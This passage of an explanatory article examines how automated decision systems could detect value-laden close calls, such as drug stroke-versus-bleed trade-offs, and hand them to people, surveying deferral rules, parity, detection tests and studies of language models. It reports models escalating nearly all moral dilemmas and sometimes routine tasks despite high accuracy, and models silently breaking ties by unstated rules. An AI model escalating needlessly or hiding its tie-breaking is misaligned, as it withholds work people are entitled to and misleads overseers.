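# Flagging value-laden close calls to human decision makers

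## What is a value-laden close call, and how does it differ from an uncertain prediction?

Automated systems now advise on, and sometimes make, decisions in medicine, criminal justice and public administration. Most of them work by predicting an outcome, such as whether a patient will have a stroke or a defendant will miss a court date. But a decision also requires judging how much each outcome matters, and that judgement can be close even when the predictions are good. A *value-laden close call* is a decision whose likely outcomes are clear enough, but whose moral considerations nearly balance or point different ways under reasonable weightings. One proposal is for the system to flag such cases and leave them to a person. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang sketches a version in which designers build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human at that point.

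Suppose a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 major bleeds per 1,000 patients like the one being treated, and large trials have measured both figures precisely. Whether to prescribe it depends on a *value weight*, meaning how much one good or harm counts against another. Let *w* be the number of major bleeds that are as bad as one stroke. Measured in bleeds, the drug does 20*w* of good and 30 of harm. At *w* = 1.5 the options tie exactly, and more data would not break the tie, because a trial ten times the size would give the same figures with narrower error bars. Prescribing the drug is better by the equivalent of 10 bleeds per 1,000 patients at *w* = 2, and worse by the same amount at *w* = 1.

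Another patient might have an unusual combination of illnesses. The drug still causes 30 bleeds per 1,000, but the number of strokes it prevents could be anywhere from 5 to 60. With *w* fixed at 1.5, the drug's benefit could be anywhere from 7.5 to 90, against a harm of 30. This is *predictive uncertainty*, which is doubt about what is true or what will happen. A better trial would reduce it and very likely settle the choice.

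Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the same distinction with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would add to the war effort and how miserable his mother would be, the choice would still be hard. Wang also describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules for sharing donated livers across the United States and recorded total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance under each. The researchers could use the results to discard any rule that did worse than another on every count, but they left policymakers to decide how many deaths a fairer spread between regions was worth.

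A prediction can be confident or uncertain, and the values at stake can clearly favor one option or be closely balanced, in any combination. The usual method hands a case to a human only when the machine's confidence in its prediction is low, so it misses cases where the prediction is confident but the values are closely balanced.

| | Values clear | Values balanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction firm** | 20 strokes prevented, 2 bleeds caused. No reason to defer. | 20 strokes prevented, 30 bleeds caused. Confidence-based deferral misses it. |
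| **Prediction shaky** | A mole that may be melanoma, which everyone would treat if it were. Caught. | 5 to 60 strokes prevented, with *w* in doubt as well. Caught, but only for the prediction. |

The bottom right-hand case is easy to mishandle. A reviewer who sees "low confidence" may order more tests and learn that the true figure is 20, but still have to make a value judgment that the tests could not settle.

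### What the usual deferral rules respond to

The standard rule for when a model should withhold a prediction goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the rule is that a model should withhold its prediction whenever the expected loss from predicting is at least *c*, the penalty for withholding. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for yes-or-no predictions. The model predicts "yes" when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, predicts "no" when it is below *c*, and withholds in between. If *c* is 0.2, every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 goes to someone else. Designs of this kind are called *selective prediction*.

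Chow's rule gives different results for the two drug patients. Here the loss is the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the better one, in bleeds per 1,000 patients, with *w* fixed at 1.5. If every figure from 5 to 60 is equally likely for the patient with the unusual illnesses, prescribing is the better bet, but it turns out wrong whenever the true figure is below 20. That happens about 27% of the time, with an average loss of about 11 bleeds when it does, so the expected loss is roughly 3. The rule defers if the penalty for consulting a specialist is smaller than that. For the patient with the well-measured risks, the options are exactly tied, so the expected loss is zero and the rule never defers, however small the penalty. The expected loss would also be zero if one option were clearly better, because the system would pick it. Once a designer has fixed the value weight, the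 rule therefore cannot single out close calls between well-measured options, whatever the threshold.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced that penalty with the error that the particular decision maker is likely to make on the particular case, and called the result *learning to defer*. Its example is a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should predict despite its uncertainty. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states that the ideal rule is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. If that guess has a 70% chance of being right, the model should defer to a doctor who is right 80% of the time on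 such cases, but not to one who is right 60% of the time. More recent work allows for several experts and for consultation fees. For example, the method in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) sends each case to the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee.

All of this requires a right answer to score against. A biopsy can provide one when the question is whether a patient has melanoma, but no test or outcome can show whether a patient should take a drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 bleeds. The patient may go on to have a stroke, a bleed or neither, and none of those outcomes would show how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed. A developer could use past clinicians' prescriptions as the label, but then the model would learn what clinicians usually do and be scored on how well it matches them.

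In learning-to-defer models, people outperform the machine because they have information it lacks. This gives a good reason to ask in one situation, when the missing information is how a patient weighs the outcomes and the choice belongs to that patient. If the patient dreads a stroke twice as much as a bleed, asking settles the choice. However, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the component that chooses between the person and the machine must identify where the person does better, and that it cannot fully do so when the person's advantage rests on information hidden from the system.

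### A tie, parity, doubt and disagreement

People call a choice "close" for at least four reasons, and the drug can illustrate all of them. The simplest is a *true tie*, where everyone accepts *w* = 1.5 and the drug's good equals its harm. A small change can break a true tie. If the drug prevented 21 strokes instead of 20, it would do 31.5 of good against 30 of harm, and the doctor should prescribe it.

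*Parity* is a sturdier concept. Two options are on a par when neither is better and they are not equal, so a small improvement to one does not settle the choice. Chang (2002) sets out the test for parity, the small-improvement argument, in *The Possibility of Parity*. When A is neither better nor worse than B, the test compares B with A+, a slightly improved A. If A and B were equal, A+ would be better than B, so if A+ is not better, A and B are not equal. Chang's example is a choice between careers as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher. For someone who finds neither better, another $1,000 on the lawyer's salary need not make law the better choice.

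The test applies to the drug too. Suppose that any *w* from 1 to 2 is reasonable and that no value in that range is more correct than another. If the drug prevents anywhere from 16 to 29 strokes per 1,000, the choice stays open, because some reasonable weights favour the drug and others count against it. Preventing 25 strokes instead of 20 would make the drug plainly better, but it would not settle whether to prescribe it.

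Not every philosopher accepts parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two main rival views. On the first, either one option is better or the two are equal, but people cannot tell which. On the second, "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and the hard cases are borderline ones. Chang answers the first view with an example. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find neither nicer, and may still find neither nicer when the tea is a little more fragrant. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste this person has missed. The argument works well for drinks but is less convincing for strokes and bleeds, where no one has the same authority over the answer. Chang grants that a sceptic could accept it for coffee and tea but not for other cases.

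Chang still has to show that options on a par can be compared at all. Applied to the drug, Chang's argument starts with a version that is clearly worse than the alternative, preventing 20 strokes but causing 300 bleeds. We then remove bleeds one at a time until 30 are left. Each step is a tiny change in a single respect, and Chang's intuition is that such a small change cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. The argument is worryingly similar to the old puzzle in which plucking hairs one by one never makes a man bald. Chang acknowledges this and argues that the reasoning does not depend on vagueness, but the intuition about small steps is still disputed.

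All three views allow that a careful person can remain undecided after one option is slightly improved, so their disagreement matters less to a designer than it might seem. They differ on whether the reviewer could miss a better option. A reviewer who is undecided out of ignorance could, but one whose options are on a par could not, because neither option is better.

*Doubt about the right value weight* is a separate case, in which a clinician thinks there is a correct *w* between 1 and 2 but has no idea where it lies. The arithmetic is the same as for predictive uncertainty. If every value in that range is equally likely, prescribing has an expected loss of 2.5 bleeds per 1,000, close to the figure for the patient with the unusual illnesses. A system that used this distribution of weights would defer under Chow's rule after all. But this approach assumes that there is a true weight to discover,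 which a believer in parity denies.

The last case is *disagreement between people*. Half of a hospital's doctors think *w* is 1.2 and would withhold the drug, while the other half think it is 1.8 and would prescribe it. No individual doctor finds the case close, so if it is flagged to one of them, the patient gets whichever answer that doctor already favoured. Parity can also exist without disagreement. Wang points out that a panel of experts might agree, with complete certainty, that several weightings are permissible and that the choice is therefore hard.

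These situations call for different responses from a reviewer. More thought may help with doubt, a fair procedure may help with disagreement, and a coin flip is enough for a true tie. They are difficult to tell apart from the outside, because a model split 50/50 between two options could be facing any of them or could simply lack data. How a system might better distinguish them is a detection problem, separate from the question of whether a person should make the choice.

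### The toss-up and the preference-sensitive decision

Doctors described this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In 1981, the physicians Jerome Kassirer and Stephen Pauker gave the name "toss-up" to a clinical choice whose options have nearly the same expected value once an analyst has entered the probabilities and how much each outcome matters. A toss-up is therefore a near tie under one set of weights. The well-measured drug is a toss-up at *w* = 1.5, but for a patient whose own weight is 3, it does twice as much good as harm.

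The other source of the idea is the *preference-sensitive decision*, a medical choice between reasonable options that depends on what the patient values. The term comes from the work of John Wennberg, who found that treatment rates varied from place to place in ways that disease rates could not explain. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* (Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick, 2009) gives early breast cancer as the model case. Removing the breast and conserving it lead to roughly the same mortality, but they differ in their effects on body image, sexuality and the chance that the cancer returns locally. The case fits the definition of a value-laden close call well because the prediction is firm and the values are balanced.

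Their formal definition is looser. It covers cases where evidence that one treatment is superior "is either not available or does not allow differentiation", so it includes both missing evidence and balanced values. Labelling a treatment "preference-sensitive" therefore does not show which of the two a patient faces. The label also does not always mean that the options are close on average. *A review of decision support, risk communication and patient information tools* (Flynn, Ford and colleagues, 2013) applies the term to clot-dissolving treatment for stroke, which significantly reduces long-term disability and does not raise overall mortality. The choice still depends on values, because the treatment can cause a brain haemorrhage within a day or two and the benefit comes later. The patient or a relative has to weigh this risk against the benefit quickly, because treatment must begin within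 4.5 hours of the first symptoms.

The medical idea applies best to systems that advise the person who will live with the result. It fits a bail hearing poorly because the judge must weigh a defendant's liberty against the safety of strangers, and no single person's preferences can determine how much each should count.

The central empirical question is whether a person decides a flagged value-laden close call better or worse than the system would have. Few studies test this directly, and research on learning to defer cannot replace such a test. Madras and colleagues found that deferring improved accuracy or fairness even when the decision maker was biased or inconsistent, but they simulated their decision makers and scored them against known labels. The closest evidence about real people comes from clinical decision support, risk scores in courts and welfare offices, and work on *automation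 bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

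## How can a system detect a closely balanced moral trade-off?

To detect a closely balanced moral trade-off, a system needs a test that accounts for how much the outcomes matter, which confidence in a prediction does not measure. The available tests come from philosophy, survey research, chatbot training and clinical trial design. Almost all the evidence about them comes from worked examples, surveys and prototypes, so it shows which cases a test picks out but very little about what happens once a person receives them.

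### A margin around one weight

The simplest test scores both options with a single set of weights and flags the case when the scores differ by less than a threshold. For the drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 major bleeds per 1,000 patients, the benefit equals the harm when *w*, the number of bleeds as bad as one stroke, is 1.5. At that weight, a test with a threshold of 5 bleeds flags this drug and any other that causes 30 bleeds and prevents between 17 and 23 strokes.

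This rule is easy to compute and explain, but a fixed threshold flags some clear cases and misses some close ones. A drug that prevents 2 strokes and causes 1 bleed scores 3 against 1. The rule flags it because the gap is only 2, although few people would hesitate and very little is at stake. A drug that prevents 200 strokes and causes 280 bleeds scores 300 against 280. Because the gap is 20, the system prescribes it without human review, even though lowering *w* from 1.5 to 1.3 would turn a net benefit worth 20 bleeds into a net harm of the same size.

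Dividing the gap by the total at stake gives 50% for the small drug and about 3% for the large one, so a threshold of 10% would correctly flag only the large one. But the calculation still depends on setting *w* = 1.5, and the rule provides no basis for choosing a threshold of 10% over 5% or 30%.

### Several permissible weights

Wang proposes replacing the threshold with several sets of weights. The system contains several scoring models that differ only in how they weight the objectives, each representing one permissible way of making the trade-off. If the same option scores highest in every model, the system takes it. If the options score equally in every model, the system is indifferent. If the rankings differ between models, the choice is hard. The idea builds on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between two options to a jury whose members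 hold different but permissible rankings.

Suppose that counting a stroke as 1 bleed and counting it as 3 bleeds are both permissible, and that a drug prevents 20 strokes but causes 30 bleeds. At a weight of 1, the benefit is 20 and the harm is 30, so the model using that weight rejects the drug. At a weight of 3, the benefit is 60 and the harm is still 30, so the model using that weight accepts it. Because the two weights lead to different decisions, the system flags the case. If a drug instead prevents 40 strokes and causes 30 bleeds, the benefit exceeds the harm at both weights (40 to 30 and 120 to 30), so the system prescribes it.

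| Strokes prevented, bleeds caused | Margin of 5 bleeds at *w* = 1.5 | Weights of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 | 30 against 30: flag | 20 against 30, 60 against 30: flag |
| 40, 30 | 60 against 30: no flag | 40 against 30, 120 against 30: no flag |
| 2, 1 | 3 against 1: flag | 2 against 1, 6 against 1: no flag |
| 200, 280 | 300 against 280: no flag | 200 against 280, 600 against 280: flag |

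The system also still flags the choice if the drug improves slightly, as it should when two options are on a par, because under the low weight the drug remains the worse option unless it prevents at least 30 strokes.

Wang wants this machinery because standard designs cannot identify parity. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal, but an optimiser that gives each option a single score can find only that one score is higher or that the two are equal.

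Some systems avoid a single score by computing a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every count, but this does not identify close calls either. If a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes one bleed, giving it is on the front, and so is giving no drug, because that avoids the bleed. Yet few people would find the choice hard. The front also cannot distinguish parity from equality. Wang describes a shopper choosing between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Both bundles are on the front whether the shopper is exactly indifferent between them or finds them impossible to rank.

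The remaining candidate, output entropy, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, so it is as ambiguous as any 50/50 split.

Wang's argument works against a system that takes the higher score, but it is weaker against a system with a margin, which can also keep flagging a choice after one option improves slightly. When a choice has only two outcomes, a proportional margin can flag exactly the same cases as the ensemble. For example, weights of 1 and 3 flag the same drugs as a margin of about 27% around a weight of 1.73. The two methods can give different results when there is a third outcome. Suppose everyone agrees on how many days in hospital are as bad as a bleed, but not on how bad a stroke is. A 27% margin would flag close choices between bleeds and hospital days, even though every permissible weighting gives the same answer. The ensemble would flag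 only the choices where the answer depends on how bad a stroke is.

The ensemble does not detect parity by itself either, because its models would disagree in the same way if the weights 1 and 3 were two doctors' opinions, or the two ends of one doctor's guess at the true weight. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, a family of techniques that assume a correct set of weights exists and guard against not knowing it. The two approaches differ in what the designer takes the weights to mean, but either interpretation produces the same flags in the stroke case.

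The ensemble also flags hard choices that matter little. Wang's example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Picking arbitrarily is fine in such cases, so a designer would need a separate measure of what is at stake. The ensemble also raises the same flag when one model out of a hundred disagrees with the rest as when the models split evenly. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept, does not test whether engineers could build it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

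### Predicting when people would hesitate

A developer who does not want to choose weights could instead collect cases where people hesitated and train a model to predict hesitation. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) worked out what such a model must capture. They described two patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants, and asked people which one should receive the only available kidney. Some participants could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient.

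In their models, each possible response has a score, and the person gives the response whose score is highest after random noise is added to each. Let *u*(A) and *u*(B) be how strongly the person values giving the kidney to patient A and to patient B, and let λ be a personal threshold. The models differ in how they score a coin flip and a choice of A. The score for choosing B is the score for choosing A with the patients swapped.

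| Model | Score for choosing A | Score for a coin flip | When the person hesitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | *u*(A) − *u*(B) | λ | The patients have similar claims |
| Large difference | *u*(A) − *u*(B) | 2 × (gap between *u*(A) and *u*(B)) − λ | One patient has a much stronger claim |
| Both undesirable | *u*(A) | λ | Neither patient has a good enough claim |
| Both desirable | *u*(A) | 2 × (lower of *u*(A) and *u*(B)) − λ | Both patients have strong claims |
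| Conflict | A's smallest advantage over B on any one feature | λ | Neither patient is better on every feature |

The models calculate the probability of a response by raising *e* to the power of its score and dividing by the sum of the same quantity for all three responses. This makes the small-difference model a version of the margin rule with noise added. With λ at 1, the chance of a coin flip is 55% if the two patients' values differ by 0.5 and 27% if they differ by 2.

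People who would like to flip a coin may still favor one option when they have to choose, although researchers often assume they pick at random. McElfresh and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient, and 751 of their 900 votes (83%) went to the more popular patients. Another 62 people could also flip a coin. They gave 581 votes to the more popular patients and 74 to the others, and flipped the coin 275 times. Splitting those flips evenly, as random choice would predict, gives the more popular patients only 77% of the votes. Leaving the flips out gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice.

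People who hesitate often lean one way, and forced choices hide the hesitation. When one patient had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants who had to choose between them overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less. But most participants who were allowed to flip a coin instead did so. A detector trained on ordinary forced-choice data would treat this as an easy case.

In a second survey, 132 people each made 40 random comparisons with the coin available. McElfresh and colleagues removed the 26 people who never used it and found the model that best fitted each remaining person. The small-difference model fitted best for 29 people, the both-desirable model for 22 and the large-difference model for 11. A general-purpose neural network fitted best for 30, but it doesn't explain why they hesitated. The conflict model was not the best fit for anyone.

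This weakens the case for using predicted hesitation as a test of closeness. For about a quarter of these people, a coin flip seems to mean that the options are close. For another fifth, it seems to mean that both patients deserve a kidney, which can be true even when one has a stronger claim. The large-difference group is harder to explain, but McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people flip a coin to avoid a difficult decision or responsibility for it.

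Hesitation can also come from missing facts. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about similar kidney choices. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their decision. Four participants, possibly including some of those six, changed their opinions during the interview. A model trained on answers like these would flag some cases that need more information, such as a blood test result, along with those that need a value judgement.

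*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) measures hesitation without asking participants about it. Each participant sees the same conflict between two values twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. Anyone whose choice flips counts as nearly indifferent, and the share of people who flip shows which conflicts are closest across the population. This avoids the ambiguity of a coin flip, but a careless participant who always picks the first option will also be counted as nearly indifferent. The measure also does not transfer to AI models, because the paper treats a model's flips as sensitivity to the order of the options rather than moral conflict.

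### Conflicting principles and disagreeing models

Developers often train chatbots to follow written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A system could flag a case when its principles favour different answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three situations that can arise when comparing two possible answers. There is *consensus* if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, *conflict* if two principles favour different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favours either. Under conflict or indifference, the principles do not settle which answer is better, so whoever compares them has to use discretion.

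They applied the definitions to two datasets of human preferences that developers use to make chatbots safer. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. People could manage to review that many cases, but principles can conflict without the choice being close. Wang points out that this definition of conflict amounts to a Pareto front. "Prevent strokes" and "avoid bleeds" conflict over every drug in the table above, including the one that prevents 40 strokes and causes 30 bleeds.

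A designer could try to narrow the test with another of Buyl and colleagues' measures, which records how often people side with one principle when it conflicts with another. A rate near 50% might mean that people find the two principles evenly matched. But *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* reports that people's trade-offs between values depend on the scenario and do not follow one overall ranking. People might choose honesty over kindness about half the time overall, even if they clearly favor one or the other in almost every individual case.

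Consensus among the principles is also less reliable than it sounds. The human annotators went against it in 29% of the relevant pairs in one dataset and 14% in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such cases as people misreading or ignoring the principles. A simpler possibility is that the annotators were applying other principles, since neither dataset came with a complete list and Buyl and colleagues borrowed their 21 from a separate project. A system that checks only for conflict would miss any close call that depends on a consideration nobody wrote down.

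A related approach compares AI models with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and collected answers from 12 models. Another model then rated each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They calculated the standard deviation of the 12 ratings for each value and used the larger one as the disagreement score. A score of 1.5 or more counts as high. For example, if six answers are rated 1 on a value and six are rated 5, the standard deviation is 2, which is above the threshold. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

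This score can miss the most evenly balanced requests. If all 12 models gave a carefully neutral answer, each would score 3 and the disagreement would be zero. The score also picks up many disagreements that have nothing to do with balance. For example, one request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Most people would not call that a moral dilemma, but models may differ on it because their developers gave them different priorities.

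Zhang and colleagues were looking for faults in the rules that developers write for their models. They found that all five OpenAI models broke OpenAI's published rules 5 to 13 times as often on high-disagreement requests, and they traced many of these failures to contradictions or ambiguities in the rules. Better drafting would fix some of these failures, but it would not resolve a true close call.

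### Mathematical equipoise

Doctors use the word *equipoise* when no treatment is clearly superior, which is the ethical condition for randomly assigning patients to treatments. Selker, Daudelin and colleagues turned this into a calculation for individual patients, called mathematical equipoise, in *The use of patient-specific equipoise to support shared decision-making for clinical care* (2019). Their prototype, KOMET, is for choosing between replacing an arthritic knee and treating it without surgery.

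KOMET predicts the patient's pain and physical function a year later under each of two treatments, both on scales from 0 to 100. It plots each treatment as a point on a graph of pain against function. Around each point it draws a circle based on the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the real outcome for 95% of such patients. If the circles overlap and the points are no more than 20 apart, the software shows an alert and prepares a form for discussing a clinical trial.

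The overlap depends partly on how good the predictions are. KOMET's models explain only about a third of the variation in patients' pain and function, so the circles are wide. A more accurate model would shrink them and remove some of the alerts, even if nobody's values changed. Alerts caused by uncertain predictions make sense for recruiting patients to a trial, because a lack of evidence is a good reason to run one. But a patient deciding about surgery needs to know whether the treatments lead to similar results or the predictions are too imprecise to show a difference.

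The 20-point limit is flawed in a different way because it treats one point of pain as equal to one point of function, which is already a value judgment, and ignores which treatment is ahead. Suppose surgery would leave a patient 12 points better off on both scales. The two predictions would be 17 points apart, which is within the limit, so an alert would appear even though surgery is better on both. A second patient, whose pain would improve by 25 points and whose function would worsen by 25, does have to trade one outcome against the other, but the predictions would be 35 points apart and no alert would appear.

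The risks of the operation might still make the first patient's decision a close call, but KOMET does not predict harms. Selker and colleagues suggest that a later version should include them, along with different weightings of benefit and safety. That would make it more like Wang's ensemble. The software could keep its best predictions fixed and vary the weights to detect value closeness, then keep the weights fixed and vary the predictions to detect predictive uncertainty. A patient's case could trigger either alert or both.

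### Do language models notice close calls?

Early evidence suggested that language models were poor at recognising a close call from its description alone. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put McElfresh and colleagues' kidney questions to models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. People flipped the coin fairly often, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the other models, but still well below the human rate. Changing the label on the option made little difference overall. The models also seldom chose "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

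Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on real answers, using 30 from each of 132 people and keeping 10 from each person for testing. Before training, none of the models had given an indecisive answer. Afterwards they often chose the coin, but over 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive.

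These figures probably understate how well the models detect close calls. People flip coins for different reasons and at different rates, but the training examples described only the two patients and not the person answering, so the models had no way to identify habitual coin-flippers. The best of the four models predicted 66% of all answers correctly, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. A fairer test would check whether the models chose the coin on the questions where the largest share of people did.

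Newer results show that how often a model declines to decide depends heavily on what alternatives it has. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Six models, including two from the Qwen3.5 family, predicted what a person would choose, then either acted on the prediction or escalated the decision to a human. They escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B, which Dickerson and colleagues had also studied, escalated at least 97%.

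DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take these rates as a sign that the models recognise ethical dilemmas as inherently uncertain. Even if they do, recognising a dilemma is easier than recognising that it is closely balanced. The results do not separate lopsided dilemmas from balanced ones, and a model that escalates nearly everything cannot be distinguishing between them. Some of the caution also reflects a general tendency to escalate. On ordinary tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, some models escalated half of their cases when their accuracy was a little above 50%, while others did so even when they were over 90% accurate. Llama 3.3 70B was among the most cautious on these tasks too.

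Giving a model an "uncertain" option does not always stop it from answering a question that has no determinate answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about preferences that the information provided could not settle. The models tended to fill the gap with an unstated assumption, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. An explicit "uncertain" option prevented this in some settings but not others. The paper concludes that the models sometimes fail to recognise that a question has no determinate answer. The test questions were puzzles about incomplete rankings, not moral choices, but an agent that breaks moral ties by an unstated rule would never flag them.

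A model can also describe a choice as difficult and then decide it very consistently. *Crocodile Tears*, an April 2025 working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu from Harvard's Allen Lab, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B on three kinds of trade-off. A *taboo* trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A *routine* trade-off involves two ordinary values, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute. A *tragic* trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. In one, the head of a company can afford to improve either factory safety or the company's pollution record, but not both.

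The models rated the tragic trade-offs about twice as difficult as the taboo ones (4.7 versus 2.3 on average). People in earlier research split roughly evenly on tragic trade-offs, but in 52 of 60 trials the models chose the same option as each other, favouring factory safety in one scenario and flood prevention in the other. They declined to commit in only six of the tragic trials, compared with 31 of 60 routine ones.

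Hubbard and colleagues suggest that the models may not have treated these choices as tragic, since they always prioritised the more immediate threat to human safety. The order of the options may also have influenced the models, which favoured Option 1 in both tragic scenarios and by 26 to 3 in the routine trade-offs. Two tragic scenarios are too few to separate these explanations.

It does suggest basing a flag on a model's difficulty ratings. The four models mostly agreed on the tragic trade-offs, so a system that flagged disagreement between them would have missed these cases, while one that flagged high difficulty ratings would have caught them. That system would also have flagged the salary and the commute, because the models rated routine trade-offs as at least as hard as tragic ones, so it would again need a separate check on the moral stakes. Hubbard and colleagues propose that models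 alert users to moral ambiguity without recommending an action.

### Who sets the range of weights?

Of all these tests, using a range of permissible weights most cleanly separates value closeness from predictive uncertainty. But someone must first decide which weights are permissible, and that value judgement can greatly change how many cases are flagged. Suppose a drug would cause 30 bleeds per 1,000 patients at any level of stroke risk, while the number of strokes it would prevent varies evenly across a clinic's patients from 5 to 60 per 1,000. If a stroke may be counted as 1 to 3 times as bad as a bleed, the test flags 36% of the patients. A range from 1 to 2 flags 27%, and a range from 1.4 to 1.6 flags only 5%.

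The range also determines which decisions the system makes by itself. If the designers allowed only weights from 2 to 3, the system would consult no one and prescribe the drug that prevents 20 strokes, because that drug would score at least 40 against 30. A hospital that wanted more prescriptions, or fewer interruptions, could get them by ruling out the low weights. Designers could do the same with written principles. Buyl and colleagues note that removing controversial principles reduces conflict. Removing them would therefore also reduce the number of flags.

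A survey of the public shows which weights people hold, but someone still has to decide which of those weights are reasonable. If 3% of respondents thought a stroke was only half as bad as a bleed, including them would extend the range down to 0.5. The drug that prevents 40 strokes would then become a close call, because it would score 20 against 30 at the lowest weight. Excluding those respondents would mean overruling their view. Wang raises a similar problem about asking people to label hard choices for training data. Most of the public has no practice in telling parity from uncertainty or indifference, while a small group of experts who could would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy.

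Any range also has arbitrary cutoffs. With a lowest weight of 1, the system flags a drug that prevents 29 strokes and prescribes one that prevents 31, although no one could justify choosing 1 rather than 0.9 or 1.1. When a decision belongs to a single patient, the patient can at least narrow the range. In decisions about bail or donor livers, whoever runs the system has to choose the range on behalf of people who would choose differently.

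## Why hand a near tie to a person, and when is it worth the cost?

An obvious objection to flagging close calls is that they are the decisions least worth a person's time. Marvin Minsky makes the underlying argument in the "Fashion and Style" section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), crediting Edward Fredkin. The closer two options seem in appeal, the harder it can be to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. Minsky suggests making such choices the way one made them before, which saves the most effort when the decision is hardest. By this reasoning, a system that finds a near tie should pick either option and keep the reviewer's time for cases where a mistake would be serious.

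The argument works for one of Minsky's own examples, whether a chair should have square or round legs. But Minsky adds that people should stop reasoning only when they are fairly sure that more thought would waste time. Two options can look equal on average even when one is much better, and then more thought can be very useful.

### What a perfect reviewer adds

Let *u* be the true advantage of option A over option B. The system does not know *u*, because it does not know the right value weight. Its best estimate is *m*, and the standard deviation *s* measures how far the truth is likely to be from that estimate. If the doubt follows a bell curve, *u* is within *s* of *m* about two-thirds of the time. Left to itself, the system takes A when *m* is positive and B when it is negative. A perfect reviewer knows *u* and always picks the better option. On average, this reviewer adds

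*s*·φ(*m*/*s*) − |*m*|·Φ(−|*m*|/*s*).

Here |*m*| is the size of the lead the system gives the option it ranks first. φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which is 0.40 at the centre and 0.24 one standard deviation away. Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point, so Φ(−|*m*|/*s*) is the chance that the option ranked first is the worse one. The reviewer adds the difference between the two options when they reverse the system's choice, and nothing when they agree with it. The formula averages over both cases.

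When *m* is 0, the second term disappears and the reviewer adds 0.40*s*, the maximum for a given *s*. The gain falls to 0.08*s* when the system's preferred option leads by one standard deviation, and to less than 0.01*s* when it leads by two. Deferral is therefore worthwhile when the options are closely matched and much depends on the weight.

Suppose that, for the drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 major bleeds per 1,000 patients, the system's best guess at *w*, the number of bleeds as bad as one stroke, is 1.5. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.3, so *w* has about a 90% chance of being between 1 and 2. The options tie on average, but *s* is 20 × 0.3 = 6 bleeds, and a perfect reviewer adds a benefit equal to preventing 2.4 bleeds per 1,000 patients. A drug that prevents 2 strokes and causes 3 bleeds is just as evenly balanced, but its *s* is only 0.6 and the reviewer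 adds 0.24. Fredkin's objection is therefore much stronger for the second drug. It would be completely right for both drugs if everyone knew that *w* was exactly 1.5, because *s* would then be 0 and a reviewer would have nothing to find out.

The amount at stake can matter more than how close the call is. A drug that prevents 200 strokes and causes 280 bleeds is ahead by 20 bleeds on the system's best guess, so it is not tied. But its *s* is 60, and a perfect reviewer adds a benefit equal to preventing about 15 bleeds, six times as much as for the drug that ties exactly.

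### A reviewer who makes mistakes

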